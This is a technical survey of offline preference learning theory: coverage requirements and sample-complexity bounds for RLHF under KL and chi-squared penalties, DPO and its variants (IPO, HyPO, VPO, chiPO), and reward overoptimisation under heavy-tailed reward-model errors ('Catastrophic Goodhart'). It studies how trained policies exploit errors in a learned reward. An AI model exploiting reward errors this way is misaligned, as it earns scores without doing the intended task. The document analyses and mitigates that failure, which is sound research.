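The 1/n rate holds only once the dataset is large enough for the penalty in use. Ji and colleagues work out both regimes for problems with S prompts, A responses per prompt, no shared structure between rewards, and a largest density ratio of C at the optimum. Up to logarithms, the best achievable worst-case loss is

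- ηSAC/n when n is above η²SAC
- √(SAC/n) when n is below it.

KL-PCB achieves both rates. At the crossover, both equal 1/η = β, so the fast rate begins only when the guaranteed loss is as small as β.

The next table applies these formulas to the running example with 10,000 numerical scores, setting constants and logarithms to 1. The last column is the optimum's penalised score minus the loss bound. It is a guaranteed minimum for the true reward, because the penalty can only lower a policy's score.

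| β | Average reward of the optimum | Samples before the fast rate begins | Bound on penalised loss | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 8 | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 1,200 | 0.031 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 28,000 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 120,000 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

The fast rate applies in the first two rows and the slow rate in the last two, but the guaranteed reward is much higher in the last two. A strong penalty makes the loss small partly because it sets a benchmark that is easier to match. With a weak penalty, the guarantee depends on KL-PCB's allowances for error, so it does not apply to a learner that uses the fitted reward without them.

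The factor A in the slow regime is surprising, because the corresponding bound without a penalty is √(C/n) for a single prompt. The difference comes from ties between responses. Suppose the reference chooses uniformly among A responses, a third of which are equally good and the rest slightly worse. Without a penalty, the benchmark can be a single good response, with a density ratio of A. With even a tiny KL penalty, the optimum spreads over all the good responses, and its density ratio is only 3. The learner still has only n/A samples of each response, so it cannot reliably detect differences smaller than about √(A/n). A small density ratio may therefore make the data look more informative than they are when there are many good answers. For text, A is so large that these bounds are useless unless the reward class lets the learner generalise between responses.

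### Forward KL

In their 2026 paper, Zhao and colleagues prove the first 1/ε bounds for the forward KL penalty. Earlier work required 1/ε² samples and a form of all-policy coverage. The new algorithm, FKL-PCB, follows the same steps as KL-PCB, except that it raises negative reduced rewards to zero and uses the forward KL optimum in the last step. With no structure shared between responses, it needs about

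η · C² · S · A/ε

samples. The coverage factor is squared, compared with a single factor of C for reverse KL.

KL-PCB's proof does not carry over. The forward KL loss has a similar formula with an intermediate policy, but its derivative can have either sign even when every estimate is too low. The new proof bounds the loss directly, by

2η · E_ref[(ρ* · error)²]

where ρ* is the optimum's density ratio. The corresponding bound for reverse KL is η · E_ref[ρ* · error²], so forward KL gives more weight to errors on responses that the optimum makes much likelier.

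This bound can be very loose. In the running example at β = 0.60, the forward KL optimum has an average reward of 0.416 and a density ratio of 36 for C. If the learner underestimates C's reward by 0.1, the bound is 0.44 but the actual loss is 0.004. This is close to the loss of 0.003 for a reverse KL optimum with the same average reward. The paper's lower bound uses a uniform reference policy and contains no coverage factor. The researchers leave the correct dependence on coverage as an open problem.

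The size of the density ratio is a more serious difficulty. In the earlier example where the reference policy answers C with probability 0.0001, the forward KL optimum answers C 35 per cent of the time, so the density ratio is about 3,500 and its square is about 12 million. Single-policy coverage is a weak requirement only if the benchmark is easy to cover, and the forward KL optimum may not be.

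### Why chi-squared removes the coverage term

The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues also covers penalties whose function f is strongly convex, meaning that its second derivative is at least some α > 0 everywhere. Half the chi-squared divergence has α = 1. Neither KL divergence qualifies, because the second derivative is 1/ρ for reverse KL and 1/ρ² for forward KL, and both approach zero as ρ grows. For strongly convex f, about

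η · log 𝒩/(α·ε)

samples are enough, with no coverage factor and no pessimism. The learner simply fits the reward and optimises. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on η, α and ε is right.

The reason is how quickly each density ratio responds to a change in reward, shown below with the normalising constant held fixed.

| Penalty | Increase in ρ per unit of reward | Weight on a squared reward error | Coverage factor in the bound |
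|---|---|---|---|
| ½χ² | η | π_ref | None |
| Reverse KL | ηρ | π_ref · ρ | C |
| Forward KL | ηρ² | π_ref · ρ² | C² |

Under ½χ², the loss from an error in C's reward is proportional to C's reference probability of 0.01. C appears in only one sample in a hundred, so the squared error in its estimated reward is large, but the small weight offsets this exactly. The loss depends on the average squared error over the reference policy's responses, which is what the data measure. At β = 0.25, underestimating C's reward by 0.1 causes a loss of 0.0002 under ½χ², compared with 0.0033 under reverse KL.

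Wu and colleagues find a similar pattern for online learning with general f-divergences. Their bound on the loss contains a constant that measures how fast the density ratio grows, in relative terms, as reward increases. By the formulas above, this constant is 1 for reverse KL and equals the largest density ratio for forward KL.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the missing coverage factor to the stronger chi-squared penalty, which keeps both the learned policy and the optimum close to the reference. At β = 0.25, the ½χ² optimum answers C less than 5 per cent of the time and has an average reward of 0.17, compared with 0.42 for reverse KL and a best possible reward of 1. A learner can approach the ½χ² optimum without knowing much about C, so the missing factor does not mean that the penalty lets it find rare, excellent answers with little data.

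If the developer weakens the penalty to improve the benchmark, η rises, and so does the amount of data needed. With rewards between 0 and 1, the density ratio of the ½χ² optimum is at most 1 + η, so a benchmark that makes some response 80 times as likely as it is under π_ref needs η of at least 79. The next table compares how much data the two penalties need in the running example, assuming numerical scores and a squared error of 1/(n·π_ref) for each response. Dividing a data factor by n gives an approximate bound on the penalised loss.

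| Comparison | Reverse KL: β and average reward | Data factor | ½χ²: β and average reward | Data factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same β | 0.25, 0.42 | 120 | 0.25, 0.17 | 12 |
| Same reward | 0.25, 0.42 | 120 | 0.082, 0.42 | 37 |
| Same, higher reward | 0.127, 0.90 | 670 | 0.0064, 0.90 | 470 |

At equal β, the chi-squared penalty appears to need a tenth of the data. At equal reward, it needs about a third, and for a demanding benchmark the advantage nearly disappears. The equal-reward comparison is also imperfect, because the two losses include different penalties.

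### The exponential limit on coverage under reverse KL

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so the reverse KL optimum's density ratio, exp(ηr)/Z, cannot exceed the limit of exp(η) mentioned earlier. The penalty and the bounded reward therefore ensure that data generated by the reference policy cover this benchmark.

The limit on the density ratio is about 55 at β = 0.25 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. In the running example, the ratio cannot exceed 100 because C has a reference probability of 0.01, but many of a language model's responses are much rarer. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in a million, and all others have a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives this response 2.2 per cent of the time, a density ratio of about 21,600. A million samples from the reference policy would contain it about once.

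The lower bound for reverse KL allows density ratios up to exp(η/4), so in the worst case the amount of data needed grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. KL-PCB needs that much data only when the optimum relies on poorly covered responses.

The same limit explains why a learner can sometimes do without pessimism. If the fitted rewards also lie between 0 and 1, the intermediate policy in the proof has a density ratio of at most exp(η), whatever the errors are. Its average squared error is then at most exp(η) times the error on the data, which gives a loss of about

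η · exp(η) · log 𝒩/n

Ji and colleagues attribute a bound of this form to a 2025 paper by Wu and co-authors on greedy sampling, which uses the fitted reward without subtracting an allowance. They describe the bound's dependence on η as exponentially worse than KL-PCB's. In the running example, the difference is small at β = 0.25, where the factor is 55 for greedy sampling and 30 for KL-PCB. At β = 0.1, the factor is 22,000 for greedy sampling and at most 100 for KL-PCB.

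### Preferences that no reward explains

All these results assume that each response has a reward. Human preferences may be circular, and then there may be no best response. A common replacement for the optimal policy is one that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Such a policy always exists, although it may have to choose randomly among responses.

Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to find a winning policy. For example, suppose the reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and people prefer A and B equally often. In one possible world, C always beats A but loses to B three times in four, so "always B" is a winning policy. In another, C always beats B but loses to A three times in four, so "always A" is a winning policy. Each of these policies has a density ratio of only 2, but the data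 can't distinguish the two worlds because it never includes C.

The data look the same in both worlds, however many comparisons people make. A learner that uses only A and B will lose at least 62.5 per cent of its comparisons with C in one of the worlds. Using C as well helps a little, but some opponent still wins at least 58 per cent of the time in one of the worlds. Assuming that preferences come from a reward would rule out both worlds, because A and B would have equal rewards and so would do equally well against C. Without that assumption, covering the winning policy alone is not enough, because the data must also show how it does against its possible rivals.

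A KL penalty restricts the rival policies too. In a KL-regularised game, two policies compete and each incurs a penalty for moving away from the reference. If the reference never gives C, neither player can use it at any finite penalty. If the reference gives C rarely, the density ratio of any player's best reply is at most exp(η), as before, because win probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zhang and co-authors that obtains a similar fast rate for offline learning in multiplayer games.

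This protection also weakens as the penalty strength β falls. Suppose that in the first world the reference policy answers C 1 per cent of the time, and A and B equally often otherwise. Against a learner that always answers A, the best reply at β = 0.25 uses C only 7 per cent of the time and wins 53 per cent of comparisons. At β = 0.05, it uses C almost always and wins nearly every comparison.

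## Does direct preference optimisation need stronger assumptions?

The methods analysed so far fit a reward first and then choose a policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and co-authors introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Both approaches aim at the reverse KL optimum, and on a small problem with plenty of data they return the same policy. But in the worst case DPO needs data that cover every policy it might choose, because its loss does not control the probability of responses that nobody compared.

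### Reading the reward off the policy

The reverse KL optimum for a reward r is π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Every policy with the same support as the reference is therefore optimal for some reward, called its implicit reward. Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over all possible responses, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Putting this difference into the likelihood of the votes gives the DPO objective, which the learner maximises over policies:

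sum over comparisons of log σ(β log ρ(winner) − β log ρ(loser))

Here ρ is again the density ratio π/π_ref. The learner can evaluate the objective using only the probabilities that π and π_ref assign to stored responses.

In the running example at β = 0.25, the optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259. The corresponding values of β log ρ are −0.19, 0.31 and 0.81. Each is 0.19 below the true reward, so the reward gaps of 0.5 and 1 are correct.

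The derivation assumes that the model class contains the penalised optimum. If a network cannot represent that policy, its implicit reward cannot match the true one. The derivation also assumes that π_ref is positive wherever the policy is, because the density ratio is otherwise infinite. Huang and colleagues build this second assumption into the objective by assigning −∞ to any policy that violates it.

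Song and colleagues point out that the usual claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent relies on the further assumption that the implicit reward is correct for every response. Training on a sample can at best make that reward accurate on average over the responses the data policy produces.

### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose that no comparison in the running example includes C, and that the votes between A and B give the correct gap of 0.5. At β = 0.25, DPO then fixes the ratio of B's probability to A's at about 0.74. C's probability does not appear in the loss, so a policy that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.57, 0.42 and 0.01 has the same loss as one with probabilities 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90. The second policy's average reward is 0.92 if C is the complete answer, but only 0.02 if C is worthless.

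The same votes give a reward model just as little information about C, but bounding its scores limits the consequences. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and A scores 0, RLHF gives C a probability between 0.006 and 0.26.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail when π_ref is both the data policy and the anchor, even under a strong accuracy assumption. They assume that the implicit reward, with the correct constant included, has a mean squared error of at most ε on samples from the reference. Suppose the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.91, 0.09 and 0, and the penalised optimum at β = 0.25 is (0.578, 0.422, 0). If the implicit rewards of A and B are each 0.05 too low, the mean squared error is only 0.0025 and the gap between A and B is still exactly right. But both probabilities fall by a factor of e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, and the remaining 18 per cent goes to C. Since the reference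 never produces C, the reverse KL is infinite and the penalised score is −∞. The same happens for any positive ε.

Song and colleagues conclude that DPO needs global coverage, a form of all-policy coverage in which no policy's density ratio exceeds some number C_glo. They prove the same for identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. IPO trains the difference in log density ratio between the winner and the loser towards a fixed target of 1/(2β). If the data contain only A and B, this again determines the ratio of their probabilities but not the probability of C.

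The divergence is infinite only if C's reference probability is exactly zero, which a language model's output layer does not normally assign. C's absence from the sample is not enough. If C had a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰, the policy in the example would have a reverse KL of about 12 and a penalised score of −2.7, compared with 0.11 for the optimum. The theorem also shows only that accurate training is compatible with a bad policy, not that training from the reference model would produce it. The convention Huang and colleagues adopt would exclude the policy.

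Another construction by Song and colleagues works even when the reference gives every response a nonzero probability. Suppose the reference gives some response a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the implicit reward is too high by 10 for that response and correct for all others. The mean squared error is only 0.01, but at β = 0.25 the policy gives this response almost every time, and the forward KL from the reference exceeds 30. If the probability is instead 1/n⁴ and the error is n, the mean squared error approaches zero as n grows, while the forward KL increases without limit.

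Global coverage is also sufficient, and limits DPO's shortfall from the penalised optimum to at most a constant times C_glo · √ε. In the running example C_glo is 100, so with constants and logarithms set to 1, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 requires a root-mean-square error of 0.001. The error rate given earlier for fitted rewards is κ² divided by the number of comparisons, so reaching that error takes about 26 million comparisons.

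A restricted policy class can supply the missing information. If the reward must be linear in completeness, as in an earlier example, the A–B votes also determine C's probability. At β = 0.1 the policy answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.004, 0.057 and 0.94. DPO has lowered the probabilities of both responses in the data and raised that of C, the best response, which the data never included.

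Song and colleagues use this kind of extrapolation to explain why DPO often lowers the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses. Their proof appears to contain an error, because its reward weights make the unseen response the worst of the three. Swapping the two weights fixes the example.

### How fresh samples weaken the requirement

Two-stage RLHF samples responses from the policy during training, so it can measure the reverse KL directly and penalise it. Song and colleagues show that if the fitted rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the resulting policy has a reverse KL of at most 2R′/β. The data then only need to cover the policies within this distance of the reference, which form a "KL ball". The shortfall is at most a constant times C_ball · √ε, where C_ball is the largest density ratio of any policy in the ball and is at most C_glo.

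The bound on the fitted reward is essential. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also fail on their counterexample if the reward model could give C an arbitrarily high score. Clipping or normalising a reward model's scores is standard practice. But DPO's implicit reward is a log density ratio, and Song and colleagues see no natural policy class that would bound it for every response.

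The advantage of the KL ball depends on its size. In the running example, a policy with a reverse KL of 0.92 can have a density ratio of at most 34, compared with 100 for an unrestricted policy. But at β = 0.25 and R′ = 1, the ball has a radius of 8, and even "always C" has a divergence of only 4.6, so the ball contains every policy and C_ball equals C_glo.

For text, even a small KL ball can contain policies with enormous density ratios. If a policy gives a response 1 per cent of the time and the reference probability is 10⁻³⁰, the density ratio is 10²⁸, but this adds only about 0.64 to the reverse KL. The previous section's limit on the density ratio, exp(1/β), is more informative, at about 55 for β = 0.25, but it requires fitted rewards between 0 and 1. Much of RLHF's theoretical advantage over DPO therefore comes from the bounded reward model.

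Since a small KL divergence does not bound density ratios, Song and colleagues conjecture that covering only the penalised optimum is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty. They add that such coverage would be enough with the explicit pessimism of Zhan and colleagues, but that this pessimism is impractical for language models.

As a remedy, Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds a reverse KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it from the policy's own samples. It needs neither a reward model nor new human votes. In the example without C, even a very small penalty is enough to single out one of the policies with equal DPO loss, and that policy gives C a probability of about 0.015. They prove an RLHF-style guarantee for a version that enforces the KL limit exactly, but the practical algorithm uses a penalty weight that developers have to tune.

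### Pessimism through a supervised loss

Liu and co-authors, in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), and Cen and co-authors, in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), add a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss. The second method is known as VPO. Huang and colleagues trace this approach to a pessimistic problem:

maximise over π the minimum over r of α · (E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r)

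L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the votes under r, and α sets how strongly the method favours pessimistic rewards. The inner minimisation works like FREEHAND's, but it penalises rewards that fit the votes poorly instead of restricting them to a confidence set. According to Huang and colleagues, Liu and co-authors prove a guarantee for this problem based on single-policy coverage.

The problem is difficult to solve for a language model, so the next step reverses the order, choosing the reward first and then the best policy for it. The best policy is the reverse KL optimum, whose penalised advantage over the reference is β log Z − E_ref[r], averaged over prompts. Expressing r as the implicit reward of that policy turns this quantity into β · KL(π_ref‖π). The learner therefore minimises

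L_DPO(π) + αβ · KL(π_ref‖π)

where L_DPO is the average negative log-likelihood of the votes under the implicit reward. The second term is the forward KL. Apart from a constant, it is the ordinary supervised loss on responses sampled from the reference.

In the example without C, a very small α makes the learner choose the policy that leaves C at its reference probability of 0.01 from among all policies with the same DPO loss. So the supervised term fixes the problem in this example, where the policy class is unrestricted.

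To reverse the order of maximisation and minimisation, the proof requires the class of rewards to be convex, meaning that the average of any two candidate rewards is also a candidate. Averaging two implicit rewards corresponds to taking the normalised geometric mean of their policies, so the policy class must contain all such means. Linear rewards with unrestricted weights satisfy this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not. Cen and co-authors prove their result in a linear setting.

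Huang and colleagues prove that the single-policy guarantee can fail without convexity. In the main part of their example, the reference policy half of the time produces a safe answer with a reward of 0.5. It produces each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and a worthless answer otherwise. One rare answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The reward class contains two functions, which differ only in which rare answer has the reward of 1.

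For large n, there is about a 13 per cent chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. Both rewards then fit the votes equally well, and the supervised term is the same for both by symmetry, so no value of α breaks the tie and the learner may choose the wrong reward. With n = 100 and β = 0.1, the resulting policy gives the bad rare answer 60 per cent of the time and the safe answer 40 per cent, for an average true reward of 0.20. Always giving the safe answer would give an average of 0.5, and that policy has a density ratio of only 2.

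The failure occurs because the class does not contain the average of the two rewards, which would give both rare answers a reward of 0.5. If it did, the supervised objective would select this average, and the learner would give the safe answer 97 per cent of the time and earn about 0.50.

A larger β would reduce the damage on this prompt, so Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which the safe answer is better than the others by only about 0.35/log n. A large β makes the learner give up much of this gain. They show that, for any α and β, the loss is at least a constant times 1/log n with probability at least 0.06. Squaring the number of comparisons only halves this bound, whereas at a rate of 1/√n, four times as many comparisons would halve the loss.

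This result disproves a general guarantee, but the supervised term may still be useful. The example relies on ties being broken the wrong way and on a small reward chosen according to n. For large β, the proven loss is only about 0.01 at n = 100 and goes to zero as n grows. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) describes the regularisers in this line of work, including that of Huang and colleagues, as partly mitigating DPO's problems.

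Setting α = 0 gives plain DPO, so the example applies to it too. With this policy class, DPO returns the same policy as two-stage RLHF with exact optimisation. The example therefore supports the conjecture by Song and colleagues about RLHF, although it measures the loss in true reward rather than penalised reward. It also gives a less favourable explanation for DPO lowering the probability of every response in the data, since here the probability moves to a bad answer.

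### χPO

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), replaces the logarithm in DPO with the link function

φ(ρ) = ρ + log ρ

The learner maximises the sum of log σ(βφ(ρ(winner)) − βφ(ρ(loser))), with the difference inside σ clipped to [−2R, 2R]. Rewards range from 0 to R.

The derivation follows DPO's, starting from the optimal policy under the penalty β(½χ² + KL). The chi-squared part provides the pessimism, and the KL part keeps every probability positive so that the learner can recover the reward from the policy. The weight on the KL part can be any positive fraction of the weight on the chi-squared part without changing the guarantee.

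The chi-squared penalty works because it grows faster than the error it has to offset. Let ε now be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward gaps on pairs from the reference. When the first response comes from another policy π, the average gap error is at most about ε√(1 + χ²). The χPO policy maximises its own implicit reward minus the penalty. Leaving out constant factors, the amount by which it can overestimate itself after the penalty is therefore at most

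ε√(1 + χ²) − βχ² ≤ ε + ε²/β

The right-hand side does not depend on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. A KL penalty does not provide this protection. If a policy always gives a response that has a reference probability of one in a million, the error can be 1,000ε. The reverse KL for that policy is only 13.8, while ½χ² is about 500,000.

With probability at least 1 − δ, χPO satisfies the following bound for every benchmark policy π at once, up to a constant factor:

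J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ V·e^(2R) · √(C_π · ℓ/n) + β·C_π + V²·e^(4R) · ℓ/(βn)

J is the true average reward without a penalty, and C_π is the benchmark's average density ratio. V bounds the difference between any two implicit rewards for the same prompt, and ℓ is log(|Π|/δ), where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The second term grows with β because a strong penalty keeps the policy away from good benchmarks. The third term grows as β shrinks because a weak penalty allows overoptimisation.

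If the developer tunes β for a particular benchmark, the bound is proportional to √(C_π/n). Without knowing C_π, the developer can set β in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound is then proportional to C_π/√n. The factor multiplying 1/√n rises from 3.3 to 11 for "always B" and from 10 to 100 for "always C". Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best β from data.

The constants are large even when the reward range is small. With R = 1 and V = 2, V·e^(2R) is about 15. If we set ℓ and the remaining constants to 1, the tuned bound against "always B" is 0.49 after 10,000 comparisons, which is almost all of that policy's reward, and 0.05 after a million.

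In the example with two rare answers, at n = 100 and β = 0.1, χPO gives the bad rare answer 3 per cent of the time and earns 0.47, while DPO earns 0.20. Comparing the methods at the same β is not fair, but even when each uses its best β for this case, DPO loses about 0.08 relative to the safe answer and χPO loses about 0.02.

The guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the optimum for the mixed penalty at the chosen β. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that pairs are sampled from π_ref, and that implicit reward differences are bounded by V for every policy in the class. This bound limits every density ratio in the class to about V/β, which seems equivalent to all-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues reply that the optimum for the mixed penalty, unlike DPO's, already satisfies such a limit, so discarding policies that violate it does not exclude that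 optimum.

When C is missing from the data and the policy class is otherwise unrestricted, χPO's loss, like DPO's, has no term for C, so the bound is what limits C's probability. With V = 2 and β = 0.25, the bound limits that probability to about 7 per cent under χPO, while the same bound on DPO's implicit rewards would allow 95 per cent. Clipping the training objective does not enforce this limit, because it applies only to pairs in the dataset. Huang and colleagues also analyse χ²-RLHF, which fits a separate, bounded reward model and optimises a chi-squared penalty. Its guarantee doesn't depend on V, but it requires realizability for both the reward class and the policy class.

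### A yardstick for DPO and its variants

Agarwal and colleagues do not start from the reverse KL optimum. They study every method that minimises some loss of the difference

log(π(winner)/μ(winner)) − log(π(loser)/μ(loser))

where μ is a base policy. DPO and IPO both use μ = π_ref, with a logistic and a squared loss respectively. Setting μ = 1 removes the reference from the loss.

The benchmark Agarwal and colleagues use is a policy in the class that minimises the expected loss separately for every prompt and pair of responses. It depends on how people vote but not on which responses they compared. The paper uses this benchmark because earlier work had shown that methods of this kind cannot, in general, reach a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy.

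For the logistic loss under the Bradley-Terry model, the yardstick is proportional to μ · exp(r/β). With μ = π_ref, this is the reverse KL optimum. With μ = 1 and β = 0.25 in the running example, the yardstick answers C 87 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for DPO. The base policy μ does not appear in the bound itself, but it changes the yardstick. Removing the reference therefore affects more than computation, because it changes both the data needed to cover the yardstick and what the policy class must be able to represent. In the example, the yardstick's largest density ratio rises from 26 to 87.

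The squared loss has a different difficulty. Its best-fitting gap is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the first response wins. In the running example, 2p − 1 is 0.245 for B over A, 0.245 for C over B, and 0.462 for C over A. The first two add up to 0.490 rather than 0.462, so no policy can match all three exactly. The mismatch is small, and Agarwal and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for approximate realizability.

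The proof has three steps:

1. If the trained policy's expected loss is within ε of the yardstick's, and the loss has curvature c, the mean squared error in its log-probability gaps is at most 2ε/c on the data.
2. A coverage constant C turns this into an error of at most 2Cε/c under the yardstick. Only the yardstick has to be covered.
3. A bound on the normalising constants converts the error into a bound on KL(yardstick‖π).

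Curvature matters because a flat loss hardly changes when the policy changes. DPO's logistic loss has a curvature of 0.20 at a reward gap of 1, 0.007 at a gap of 5, and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. When a response wins its only comparison, DPO is pushed towards the large gaps where the loss is flat. IPO's squared loss has its minimum at a finite gap and the same curvature everywhere. In a summarisation experiment, Agarwal and colleagues estimated a curvature of about 0.0007 for DPO at the end of training, compared with 2 for IPO.

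Agarwal and colleagues' coverage condition applies only to the yardstick, but another of their assumptions can imply the global coverage that Song and colleagues show DPO needs. They assume that the log-probability of every response, under μ and under every policy in the class, is at most M in absolute value (they write M as R/4). No density ratio relative to μ can then exceed e^(2M), so global coverage holds with C_glo = e^(2M) if μ is also the data policy. In the running example, M must be at least 4.6, which makes this bound at least about 10,000. One inequality in the third step also has a factor that grows exponentially with the largest error in log-probability.

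The other guarantees also restrict the policies that training might return, in different ways:

| Guarantee | Policies the data must cover | What restricts the other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, Song and colleagues | All | Global coverage itself |
| RLHF with a KL penalty, Song and colleagues | Those in a KL ball | Bounded fitted reward |
| DPO with a supervised loss, as analysed by Huang and colleagues | Benchmark | Pessimistic reward, if the reward class is convex |
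| χPO, Huang and colleagues | Benchmark | Chi-squared penalty and bounded implicit reward differences |
| General losses, Agarwal and colleagues | Yardstick | Bounded log-probabilities |

The bound of Agarwal and colleagues also uses a different measure of closeness, KL(yardstick‖π). This averages over the yardstick's responses, so it rises when a policy gives those responses too little probability, but it depends little on where that probability goes instead. In the example where the reference never gives C, the policy that answers C 18 per cent of the time has a divergence of only 0.2 from the yardstick by this measure, although its reverse KL from the reference is infinite. A small enough divergence still limits how much true reward the policy can lose. If it is 0.02 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's average true reward is within 0.1 of the yardstick's.

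## What if the learned reward is systematically wrong?

The guarantees so far improve with more comparisons because they assume that people's votes reflect the true reward. Suppose C looks complete but contains a mistake that annotators don't notice. Its true reward is 0, yet people choose it over A in 73 per cent of comparisons. More votes then narrow the learner's estimate of C's reward around 1 instead of 0.

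### Errors that more data does not remove

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) describe two failures caused by sampling noise, in which a poor response looks good by chance or a good one looks bad. Enough comparisons correct either error.

Statistical pessimism does not protect against the unnoticed mistake in C, because KL-PCB's allowance for error shrinks as votes accumulate, and FREEHAND discards reward functions that fit the votes badly, which here include the true one. The penalty for leaving the reference policy still helps, because its strength does not depend on the number of votes.

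How much it helps depends on the penalty, and policies that rely more on C lose more. The four policies tuned earlier to a fitted reward of 0.416 now have true rewards of about 0.05 (forward KL), 0.16 (reverse KL), 0.29 (½χ²) and 0.34 (density-ratio cap), compared with 0.045 for the reference policy.

This ranking depends on which response annotators overrate. If C were as good as it looked and B were worthless, the true rewards would be 0.36, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.08, which reverses the ranking. The case for χ² or a cap therefore rests on the assumption that the worst errors are in rare responses. This assumption is often reasonable, because developers are less likely to notice scoring errors in responses they rarely see.

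### How a small KL divergence can hide a large error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* writes the fitted reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Its result depends on how X is distributed over the reference policy's responses. The distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > t) falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as it does when P(X > t) = t^(−a) for t above 1. With a = 3, one response in a thousand has an error above 10, and one in a billion has an error above 1,000.

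Now raise the total probability of the responses with errors above t from t^(−a) to 1/√t, and scale down all the others equally. For large t,

KL(π‖π_ref) ≈ (a − ½) · log t/√t

which goes to zero as t grows. The favoured responses have errors of at least t, so they add at least √t to the average fitted reward, which goes to infinity. The next table gives values for a = 3.

| t | Reference probability of errors above t | New probability | Reverse KL | Added fitted reward | χ² |
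|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 15 | 10⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 0.22 | 150 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.0045 | 15,000 | 10¹⁶ |

In the last row, the policy differs from the reference on about one answer in 10,000. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, its average true reward can be at most 0.0001 higher than the reference policy's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a general version of this result for any heavy-tailed fitted reward with a finite mean. For any target fitted reward and any positive divergence, however small, some policy reaches that reward at that divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, the policy's average true reward approaches the reference policy's as the divergence goes to zero. The result applies to language models because a learner can reweight whole responses and express the new distribution as next-token probabilities.

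The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. The penalised objective has no maximum when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the normalising constant Z is infinite. According to the paper, the outcome therefore depends on the training process, and it is more likely that the fitted reward and the divergence both grow.

A model with a limited context length has only finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The construction can still do damage at a finite t if some responses have large enough errors. Clipping the fitted reward to a fixed range prevents this but may introduce another error. The paper gives the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which has no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a large one.

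### When light tails are enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also proves a reassuring result. As β goes to zero, the average true reward of the reverse KL optimum grows without limit if

- V and X are light-tailed
- V has no upper bound
- U has a continuous distribution
- V and X are independent under the reference policy.

The paper's definition of a light tail includes exponential tails, but these are too heavy for the theorem because Z again becomes infinite when β is small enough. Normal distributions have light enough tails.

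At the optimum, the learner multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of V, so the policy earns the same true reward as if it had trained on V alone at the same β, and the error only adds divergence. Suppose V and X are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At a reverse KL of 10, the average true reward rises by 2, compared with about 4.5 without the error.

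Independence is a strong assumption, and the paper acknowledges that real reward models seem to violate it. An error that averages zero at every level of true quality is not enough. In the paper's counterexample, V is standard normal, and X is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from errors on mediocre responses. If a developer keeps only responses with scores above a rising threshold, their average true reward approaches 1 and does not keep growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among mediocre responses the selection favours those with V close to 1.)

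Related work studies the same kind of selection as a model of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. When goal and error are jointly normal, the average goal among responses scoring above a high threshold m is about

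m · (Var(V) + Cov(V, X))/(Var(V) + Var(X) + 2Cov(V, X))

They show that as the threshold on the score (the goal plus the error) increases, the goal keeps rising if it has a larger variance than the error. Otherwise it can fall. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the goal falls by 0.25 for every unit added to the threshold. Whether the goal rises or falls depends on whether it is positively correlated with the score before selection.

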